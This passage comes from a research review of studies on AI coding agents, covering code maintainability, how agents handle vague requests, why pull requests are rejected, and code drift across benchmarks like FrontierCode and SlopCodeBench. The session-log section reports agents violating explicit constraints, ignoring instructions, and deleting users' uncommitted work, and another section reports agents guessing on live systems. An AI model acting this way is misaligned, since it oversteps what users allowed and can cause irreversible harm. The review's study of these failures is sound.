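None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment found no maintainability penalty, but it could easily have missed one. The interval for the difference in completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is 22% of the comparison group's median. The researchers had planned for 128 people in this phase. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

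The measures were also rough. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are estimates from memory. CodeHealth is an average over the whole program, including files that nobody touched, which makes differences in the new code harder to see. (The lead author works at CodeScene, the company that sells the metric.)

Participants in the first phase could choose whether to use AI, so its evidence about the code itself is only suggestive. AI users had a 31% shorter median completion time. Nine of the 39 AI-assisted solutions contained newly duplicated code, the same kind of fault as the second date routine, compared with four of the 37 others. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, whereas nobody without AI added more than 660.

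### A trial with an agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 trial of how agents affect later maintenance. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small browser game based on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, the open-source tool Aider running GPT-4.1. The rest used a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

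The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot users but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding their code. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user understood their program better than about 79% of the agent users did. The agent users did only slightly better at adding features, despite starting from more accurate programs.

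The researchers' explanation is that the agent gave people better code to start from but left them less able to work with it. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, the chatbot users did better at adding features. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the agent affected how accurate the first programs were. A student who needed an agent to reach a given accuracy may be weaker than one who reached it without an agent.

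These results are consistent with *Echoes of AI*, where everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so it didn't matter how well the original author had understood it. Together, the experiments suggest that AI-assisted code may be no harder for other developers to work with, but that its author understands it less well than they would have without AI. This would affect teams that rely on authors to maintain their own code or explain it to reviewers. But Balepur and colleagues studied students, a tiny program and a model from early 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different for professionals using newer agents.

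Their trial also offers some evidence on whether agents amplify differences in skill. Students who did better on an initial skills quiz wrote more accurate programs with the chatbot, but not with the agent, because nearly everyone using the agent did well. The agent therefore narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students on the first version of a program. Skill still predicted how well students in both groups understood their programs.

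### Randomising teams instead of tasks

In METR's first trial, other developers usually reviewed the pull requests, but the outcome measure included only the author's time. If AI saved an author 20 minutes but added 30 minutes to the review, this would still count as a gain. *Echoes of AI* and the student trial had no code review.

Measuring reviewers' time would not fully solve this, because METR assigned individual tasks to be done with or without AI. If AI-assisted pull requests make a project's review queue longer, tasks done by hand wait just as long in the same queue, so the delay cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. The effect of architectural drift would also cancel out, because if AI gradually makes a program harder to change, every later task takes longer, whether or not it is done with AI. A trial could detect these effects only by assigning whole teams or projects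 instead, probably for many months, and METR's experience suggests that few teams would now agree to work without AI.

To test the amplifier claim, the trial would also need projects of varying quality. METR's first trial used only large, well-run ones, and everyone in the first phase of *Echoes of AI* started from the same program. Comparing the effect of AI in good and bad projects takes much more data than measuring its average effect. If the sample is split in half, each half has fewer tasks and the comparison combines the errors of both, so the standard error doubles. In METR's first trial, the standard error was about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale. If half of the tasks had come from badly run projects, the difference between the halves would have had a standard error of about 0.16. To be statistically significant, that difference would have had to be at least about 0.31, which means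 the ratio of time with AI to time without it would have to be 36% higher in one half than in the other. Matching the original precision would take four times as many tasks, or nearly 1,000. A trial that assigned whole teams would need even more, because tasks from the same team tend to go well or badly together.

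## What agents do with unclear requests

The developers in METR's trials listed their own tasks, so they already knew what each one meant. An agent assigned to an issue has only the issue's text and the program's files. If these leave something unclear, the agent can ask a question or pick an answer and keep working. Several experiments measure what happens in each case, and records of rejected pull requests and users' complaints provide rougher evidence from real work.

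### How a request comes to be misunderstood

A request, such as one to show on each invoice when payment is due, can be unclear or mistaken in several ways. It may leave out information, such as what to show when an invoice has no due date. It may depend on an unwritten convention, such as always formatting dates with formatDate, that nobody mentions because everyone on the team knows it. Its goals may conflict, as when the customer wants the date in large type but the invoice has to fit on one printed page. Or the request may be clear but wrong. If the customer's real problem is that clients pay late, reminder emails might help more than a date on the page.

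An agent can fill in missing information by asking the customer. But the customer has never seen the code and can't explain its conventions, so the agent must find those in the code or in written instructions. When goals conflict, someone with the authority to choose between them must decide. A clear but wrong request is the hardest to catch, because nothing prompts the agent to ask, and the finished work passes every test based on the request.

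Benchmarks mostly cover gaps in the wording of a request. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, takes short programming exercises and removes the goal, removes a premise or makes a term ambiguous. Agents may do worse when a request leaves out the codebase's conventions. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the information three agents (Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode) gather before writing code with a checked list of each task's requirements. All three covered the intent and scope of a task best. Claude Code covered only 54% of the points about code structure, and Codex 42%. An agent that misses such points could easily write a date routine when the codebase already has one.

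### Why autonomy raises the stakes

Suppose a request leaves six choices open, and on each one the agent's default suits the requester 90% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9^6, or about 53%. For the agent to get all six right 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right more than 98% of the time.

A developer using autocomplete makes the same six choices one at a time and can correct a wrong suggestion in seconds. An agent working alone makes all six and builds on them. The requester discovers a mistake only when reviewing a large change, and reversing an early choice may mean rebuilding everything that depends on it.

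Real choices are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands the purpose of a page will probably get several details wrong together, so the errors are concentrated in fewer changes and more than 53% of changes are entirely right. Choices also differ in how uncertain they are, which affects the value of asking. With six equally uncertain choices, asking about one raises the chance of complete success only from 53% to 59%. But if five of the defaults are right 98% of the time and the sixth only 60%, the chance of complete success starts at almost the same level, 54%, and asking about the sixth choice raises it to 90%.

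A wrong guess can also do damage that rewriting the code can't undo. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents vague requests for work on the systems that run software, such as executing commands and changing repositories. They found that vagueness mainly led the agents to guess rather than fail. On a live system, guessing is often worse than failing, because a failed command at least alerts someone.

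### Removing details from bug reports

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured the cost of missing information using 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects with tests that check each solution. They had a language model, GPT-4o, shorten each issue to a summary without the important details. Six other models then worked under three conditions:

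- They received the full issue.
- They received only the summary.
- They received the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue.

Every model solved more issues when it could ask questions than with the summary alone, and more still with the full issue. Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% in relative terms. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 80% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues when it asked questions, which implies roughly 50% with full issues.

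In that experiment, however, the researchers told the models that details were missing and that they should ask for them. In a separate test, the researchers made questions optional and gave each model a mixture of full and summarised issues. A mild instruction told models to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one told them that their success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Mild: vague issues where it didn't ask | Mild: full issues where it asked | Strong: vague issues where it didn't ask | Strong: full issues where it asked |
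|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Telling an agent to ask questions is the easiest remedy for vague requests, but it worked well only for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the strong instruction to ask, Llama asked about nearly everything, Deepseek asked less than before, and Qwen 3 Coder still never asked.

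Some models also asked more useful questions than others. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder got nearly the same amount of new information, but Claude asked about four questions per issue and Qwen about six. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that the simulated user didn't know, and Llama asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Asking didn't save effort either, as Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

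The experiment probably overstates how much asking helps in practice. The summaries left out more than real vague issues, which often still contain code or error messages, and real users don't always answer promptly. However, the issues are public, so some models may have been trained on the solutions. That would help them guess the missing details and make asking look less useful than it is.

### Building software from a client's brief

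All six of those models are now old. In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with much stronger models (*SWE-Clar*, 2026). They built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Several of the researchers work for Upwork. In each task, the agent receives an incomplete request for new software and can question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test.

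GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 67% (95% interval 58% to 76%). Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 63% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%, and GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest of the nine models, on 39%. Each task has about five main requirements. If these were equally hard and independent, a 67% success rate would mean that GPT-6 Astra met each one about 92% of the time, so much of the apparent weakness comes from having to meet every requirement in a task.

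The researchers compared all three conditions for only two of the weaker models:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's performance with the incomplete request and with complete requirements, and 52% of the gap for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks when it had to ask and 25 when it had complete requirements, so about half of its failures seem to come from information that it never obtained or didn't use properly. On these tasks, both models did at least as well with complete requirements as GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, did by asking.

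The 5% and 6% figures make vague requests look worse than they are. The acceptance tests run each program in a fixed way and require its output in a fixed form. An agent that never learns these details could fail the tests even if it builds something the client would happily use.

Li and colleagues also tested understanding separately, by having a second copy of each agent answer questions about the requirements after talking to the client. Depending on the model, the software met a requirement 86–91% of the time when the answer was right and 34–68% of the time when it was wrong. The models still misunderstood some requirements after asking, giving wrong answers about 3–6% of the initially missing ones even after the client had fully explained them.

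An agent that asks all its questions before it starts to build would also miss requirements that come up later. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, some perhaps only when the client saw a partial version.

These results show that clear requests help agents, but they don't establish the amplifier claim. A human freelancer with an incomplete brief would also struggle. For b2 to be positive, unclear requests must hurt a team more when it uses agents than when it doesn't, and neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks. Both benchmarks also assume the full requirements are correct, so they can't show what agents do with a request that is clear but wrong.

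### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

If agents often misread requests, projects should reject many of their pull requests for that reason. Several studies have looked for such cases in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five agents submitted on GitHub between January and July 2025. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sorted 600 rejected pull requests by their main cause. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, did the same for 306 rejected bug fixes. The two studies used different categories, but most of them match up roughly:

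| Reason for rejection | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the task or a reviewer's instructions | 3% | 1% |
| Feature the project didn't want | 4% | No such category |
| Faulty or incomplete code, or failed automated checks | 22% | 13% |
| Duplicate of other work, or replaced by it | 24% | 8% |
| Abandoned or inactive | 38% | 17% |
| Agent or its provider stopped working | No such category | 8% |
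| Other | 3% | 2% |
| No clear reason, or page no longer available | 6% | 49% |

Misread intent is rare in both columns, but this is weak evidence because, as the last row shows, Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of the 306 rejections. If all 151 came from misread requests, the share would be 50% instead of 1%. The true figure is surely in between, and a maintainer who receives something they never wanted may well close it without giving a reason. Some of the duplicates may also be second attempts, made after an agent misunderstood the request.

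Reviewers often reject pull requests without giving a reason, whether an agent or a person wrote them. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) compared 545 rejected pull requests from agents with 109 from people. They found no stated reason for 69% of the agents' pull requests and 62% of the people's. Reviewers objected to the design in 6 of the 109 human cases but only 5 of the 545 agent cases. The agents' designs may have been better, or reviewers may have been less willing to explain a design problem to an agent. In a sample of 60 agent pull requests, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) traced rejections mainly to conflicts over design and breakdowns in coordination between agents and reviewers.

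Rejection rates are a poor measure of how often agents make mistakes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) looked only at pull requests with at least one human comment, which should make the reasons for rejection easier to find. Of 353 rejections, 36% were clear failures by the agent, 31% were related to the project's workflow, such as duplicates and inactivity, and 33% still had no visible explanation.

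### What users correct during a session

Pull requests also don't show misunderstandings that a user corrects before submitting the code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these in 20,574 published records of sessions between developers and agents from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model found 16,118 breakdowns, defined as cases where the user visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Human checkers agreed with the model's findings in 93% of a sample.

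The agent misread the user's intent in 27% of the breakdowns and wrote faulty code in 18%. A breakdown could fall into more than one category. In the pull request study by Ehsani and colleagues, faulty code was far more common than misread intent, probably because users correct most misunderstandings during the session, before they reach a pull request. But the session logs are also biased, because bugs that developers fix by hand without objecting aren't counted.

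The researchers traced 44% of the cases of misread intent, or about 12% of all breakdowns, to an underspecified request. In one example, a user asked for pagination, meaning a way to move between pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. Conflicting instructions were rare, at 0.11%. These figures are approximate because the model's labels for the cause matched those of human experts only 72% of the time.

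The most common breakdown, at 38%, was violating an explicit constraint. One user made a clear request for a minimal database change that would allow empty values in one column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration.

Most breakdowns only wasted time and reduced trust, but eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting the user's uncommitted work. Among the breakdowns resolved in the logs, the agent corrected itself without any objection in only 3%. When an agent works alone, nobody can object until it submits the pull request, and by then it may have built much more on the mistake.

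Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models may be responsible, but developers also moved from agents inside code editors to terminal agents, which had less than half as many breakdowns per message. Within each kind of tool, the share of breakdowns in which the agent misread the developer's intent showed no significant trend, but the share in which it violated a constraint grew.

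Breakdowns also clustered by project. A session had a 52% chance of a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% if it didn't. This would fit the amplifier claim if badly organised projects repeatedly confuse agents. But a user who writes vague requests, or who complains more than others, would produce the same pattern.

### Specifications, plans and instruction files

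The usual advice is to write things down before the agent starts coding. A specification settles choices the request leaves open, a plan lets someone review and approve the agent's own choices, and an instruction file in the repository records conventions that apply to every task.

The evidence is strongest for giving agents a specification. In the Upwork tasks, complete requirements raised success rates by 26 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 32 for GLM-5.3 Flash, compared with letting the agent ask questions. Real specifications will probably help less, because the benchmark's requirements came from whole conversations with clients and included late details that nobody would have when writing a specification on the first day.

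The benchmark also leaves out the time it takes to write the requirements. A fuller specification raised GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of success from 49% to 75%, preventing about one failure in every four attempts. If that specification takes half an hour to write, it saves time only if a failed attempt takes more than about two hours to review and rework. For a small change, it may be faster to let the agent guess and reject the result if it is wrong.

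A plan is quicker to check than finished code, but checking it helps only if it includes the important choices. The issue-resolution benchmark that found gaps in code structure also measured how much of a complete plan each agent covered before coding. Claude Code covered about 80% of the points on where to make changes, 65% on how to make them, and 42% on constraints and testing. Codex and OpenCode scored lower but showed the same decline. Someone approving such a plan would mostly learn which files the agent intends to edit. However, an agent may handle a constraint correctly without mentioning it in the plan, and the benchmark didn't test whether human approval improves the result.

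The evidence for instruction files is mostly indirect. Abujadallah and colleagues recommend using them to list unacceptable approaches and explain how to run a project's tests, but leave measuring their effect to future work. Failed checks caused 7% of the rejections in their sample and 17% in Ehsani and colleagues' sample, and clear testing instructions could plausibly prevent some of those. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that code complexity rose less in projects with instruction files, but chance could explain the difference. A direct experiment would be much easier than a trial with human developers because researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the file.

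Even a well-written file may not be enough, because agents sometimes ignore instructions they have clearly received. Tang and colleagues found that this was a cause of about 36% of breakdowns, compared with 15% for underspecified requests. Most of the instructions they describe were given in conversation, and agents may treat instructions in a file differently. A team can enforce simple conventions with an automated check, such as one that fails whenever new code formats a date without formatDate. But it can't use a simple check like this to find out whether the customer wanted a due date or a reminder email.

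## Tests of program design and of readiness to merge

Most coding benchmarks run an agent's code and check what it does. Such tests can't show whether the code duplicates an existing routine, bypasses part of the intended design or breaks a project's conventions. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, an open-source program. The task was to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and printed the rest directly to the error stream.

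The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output gives the same result for both designs. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. Researchers have therefore asked maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, whether they would merge an agent's work. They have also made agents build on their own earlier code to see how well it supports further changes.

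### What maintainers reject

In METR's preliminary 2025 study, agents often left out tests and documentation, but the study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the results. In March 2026 METR published a larger study. Four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

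Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They didn't know who or what had written each patch they reviewed. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used that rate as its baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, METR reports 34/68, or 50%.

Before this adjustment, the share of issues on which maintainers would merge the agent's patch was 35 percentage points lower than the share on which it passed the tests. After the adjustment, the gap was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would therefore reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for how strict they are with human work. METR's standard error ignores uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on 47 patches. The baseline's 95% interval runs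 from about 55% to 81%, which would give gaps of about 18 to 30 points.

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections:

- The patch didn't properly fix the issue.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The first two are faults in behaviour that the tests missed, so design accounts for only part of the gap. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

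The agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which made the study harder on them than real work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, METR also made the test easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The issues were small too, with human patches in the sample changing about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room to damage a program's structure.

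It's unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results did, but the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October, grades whether a change is good enough to merge. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

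Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to build the benchmark's tasks from projects they maintain. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task. An agent receives a short description of the work and the project's written guidelines, and must infer what else the maintainers would want.

The maintainers don't read the agents' solutions. They write the grading criteria in advance, and software applies them. As Lu and colleagues explain, the criteria take several forms:

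- Tests check the program's behaviour. If a valid solution uses different function names, a language model first adapts the tests to fit.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that already passes there can't detect the problem.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model reads the changes and judges matters such as readability or whether the code follows the project's preferred architecture.

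Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails them. Using LOG_WARNING for the whole of a long warning was one. The score for a solution is

score = 0 if it fails any blocker; otherwise (weight of the criteria it meets) / (weight of all criteria)

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is therefore not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. No solution can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of its attempts must have cleared every blocker. If the attempts that cleared every blocker scored 80% on average, they made up about 61% of all attempts.

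Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1 as a test of mergeable fixes for real open-source issues. Version 2.0 is harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and Cognition added more criteria for thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring place.

These changes lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, widening the gap between them from about 10 points to about 28. Models evidently differ in their judgement about larger, vaguer changes much more than the older benchmark showed.

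Cognition has a conflict of interest because it also competes on the benchmark. The coding model in its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) scored 50.0% on version 1.1, close to the leaders, but only 23.9% on version 2.0, so the new criteria don't seem to favour it. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

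A low score also doesn't show that human developers would do better. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle faults in the merged version. Some changes that maintainers accepted would probably fail this benchmark.

### Agents that must extend their own code

A FrontierCode task ends after one change, so the agent never has to build on code it designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program to meet the first specification. At each later step it receives a new specification and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

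One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. The next steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions (a function is a named routine such as formatDate). The calculation starts with each function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the code can branch. Each function then gets a "mass":

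mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. None of them solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the steps. That count includes the tests from earlier steps; on the new tests alone, it succeeded at 28.1%. Across all models, the results got worse as the programs grew:

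| Average across models | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on core features | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate on error handling | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Functions with complexity of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |
| Cost of the step (first step = 1) | 1 | 2.2 |

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Duplicated structure nearly doubled, but the agents' individual lines didn't get worse, as the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

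Falling pass rates don't prove that poor structure caused the later failures, because later steps also require harder features. The benchmark's data also count against poor structure as the cause. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next step was −0.018, practically zero. Erosion correlated weakly with the next step's cost (0.167), but the number of lines predicted both pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502) better. Erosion may matter more over years of maintenance than over the benchmark's eight steps.

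*EvoClaw* (2026), another benchmark that Orlanski and colleagues cite, links agents' work across 98 milestones. Pass rates fell from 80% to 38%, but the benchmark measured only whether tests passed, so it can't separate bad structure from other causes of the drop.

### The comparison with human code

To see whether these scores are unusual, Orlanski and colleagues calculated them for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 randomly chosen commits from each project's history.

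| Measure | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' programs were much more verbose than the human projects, only 18 of which, out of 473, were as verbose as the average agent program. The difference in how much verbosity grew is harder to interpret. Each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a small, new program, which can change much of its code. In a mature project, even months of work between two sampled commits may change only a small part of the code. Of the human projects with at least five sampled commits, 68% also ended more verbose than they began, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

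Unlike the benchmark, the human projects also have maintainers who can refuse changes, and they survived long enough for researchers to collect them. The comparison shows that agents working alone write much messier code than established projects contain. It doesn't show how human programmers would do on the same 36 problems without review.

### Drift across three changes

The invoice program shows how sensible-looking changes can add up. In this invented example, the program has a function called buildInvoice, which arranges the page, and nine small functions, including formatDate. Each small function has 16 lines and a complexity of 3, so its mass is 3 × √16 = 12.

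1. A customer wants invoices to show when payment is due. The agent overlooks formatDate and writes the date rules directly into buildInvoice, with branches for missing dates.
2. The company starts selling in Germany. The agent finds the date rules in buildInvoice and adds German ones beside them, along with rules for amounts and tax labels.
3. The company wants to email reminders that quote the same details. The agent copies 30 lines from buildInvoice into a new function, buildReminder.

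| Program after | buildInvoice | buildReminder | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 lines, complexity 8 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Due date | 49 lines, complexity 11 | None | 42% | 0% |
| German invoices | 81 lines, complexity 20 | None | 63% | 0% |
| Reminder emails | 81 lines, complexity 20 | 49 lines, complexity 12 | 71% | 22% |

After the second change, for instance, buildInvoice has a mass of 20 × 9 = 180 and the nine small functions have a combined mass of 108, so erosion is 180/288. Verbosity is zero until the third change, when the 30 copied lines and their originals make up 60 of the program's 274 lines.

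All three changes could pass every test, but the program now has date rules in three places, and adding French invoices means editing all of them. If a reviewer had asked for formatDate in the first change, the second change would have put the German date rules there, and the third could have used them for the reminders. The second change was a fairly reasonable response to the code the agent found, so most of the damage comes from the first.

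One weakness of the measure is that a single borderline function can greatly change a small program's score. In the example, erosion jumps from 0% to 42% because buildInvoice crosses the threshold of 10, although it gained only three branches.

Real runs show the same habit. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to its program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of a shared routine.

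### What quality instructions change

Orlanski and colleagues also prompted three GPT models to write clean code and avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and other common faults. This comes close to a direct experiment on instruction files.

| Model | Erosion without → with | Verbosity without → with | Steps fully passed without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
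| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The paper emphasises that the programs still got worse from step to step at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4's programs improved between the first step and the last. But if two programs decline at the same rate, the one that starts cleaner stays cleaner. With the prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion was well below the human projects' 0.34, and its verbosity was close to their 0.19. Much of the gap between agents and human projects therefore seems to come from what the agents were asked to do.

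The scores may exaggerate the benefit, because the prompt warned against the same faults that the measures count. An agent can split a large function into pieces without making the program any easier to change. The loss in correctness is also uncertain. GPT 5.5 fully passed 18 of 196 steps, down from 29, but the 196 steps come from only 36 problems, so a few bad runs could account for much of the drop.

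### Asking agents to refactor

The usual remedy for drift is refactoring, or improving a program's structure without changing what it does. A second prompt in the same experiment told the agents to plan first, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. Average erosion fell for all three models, with the largest drop for GPT 5.5, from 0.49 to 0.29. The share of steps they passed in full also fell, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The prompt combined planning, refactoring and style rules, so the effect of refactoring alone is unknown.

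Refactoring can break a program in ways that its tests don't catch. Among other evidence of this, Orlanski and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dristi and Dwyer that compared how programs behaved before and after language models refactored them. The danger is probably greatest where the tests are poor, which would give well-tested projects the kind of advantage that the amplifier claim predicts.

FrontierCode tests structural rules more directly, since a maintainer can make a preferred architecture a condition of passing. The LOG_WARNING task, for example, was largely a refactoring. But the benchmark's overall score combines these rules with ordinary correctness, so the 49.1% figure doesn't measure how often agents break them. FrontierCode also penalises unnecessary refactoring. That makes sense for a single pull request, but an agent that always keeps its changes small will leave existing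 structural drift in place unless somebody asks for a clean-up.

### The model, the missing maintainer or the starting code

The amplifier claim is true only if drift depends on the code an agent starts with. If agents caused the same drift in every project, b1 would be negative for program design, but b2 would be zero.

Some of the drift comes from the model. In SlopCodeBench, every model began with an empty folder and worked without a reviewer, yet average erosion ranged from 0.49 for GPT 5.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. The software around the model seems to matter little, since Kimi K2.5 had erosion of 0.71 or 0.72 in three coding tools. The differences between models on FrontierCode 2.0 also suggest that the model contributes to the drift.

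The absence of a maintainer probably matters too. METR's maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests, and written standards greatly reduced erosion even though they are a weak substitute for a reviewer. But SlopCodeBench never included a reviewer who sent work back, so the size of this effect is unknown.

None of these studies varied the quality of the starting code. METR and FrontierCode used established projects with active maintainers, and SlopCodeBench started with no existing code. After the first step, its agents inherited programs of differing quality, but those programs also differed in length and in the problem they solved. Still, the near-zero correlation between erosion and later success does not support the amplifier claim.

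A better test would take two versions of one program that behave identically, one tidy and one eroded, and have the same agent make the same series of changes to both. Half of the runs could include a reviewer. The test should measure the cost or success of a later change rather than the erosion score, which can't exceed 1. A program that starts at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, so the tidy version might appear to deteriorate more. Human developers would also have to make the same changes without agents, since messy code slows people down too.

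## Code quality in public repositories after agents arrive

The agents in SlopCodeBench started from empty folders, and nobody reviewed their work. Public GitHub projects already have code and maintainers, and researchers can compare a project before and after it starts using an agent. But nobody assigns agents to projects at random, so the results depend heavily on how researchers identify agent-written code and what they compare it with.

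### The traces agents leave

Autocomplete leaves no mark in a project's history. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that early reports by the analytics company GitClear could therefore only compare all code from before Copilot's launch with all code from after it, whether or not Copilot had written it. Agents' work is easier to identify because Copilot's agent opens pull requests from its own account, Cursor's puts "cursor/" at the start of branch names, and Claude Code often credits itself as a co-author.

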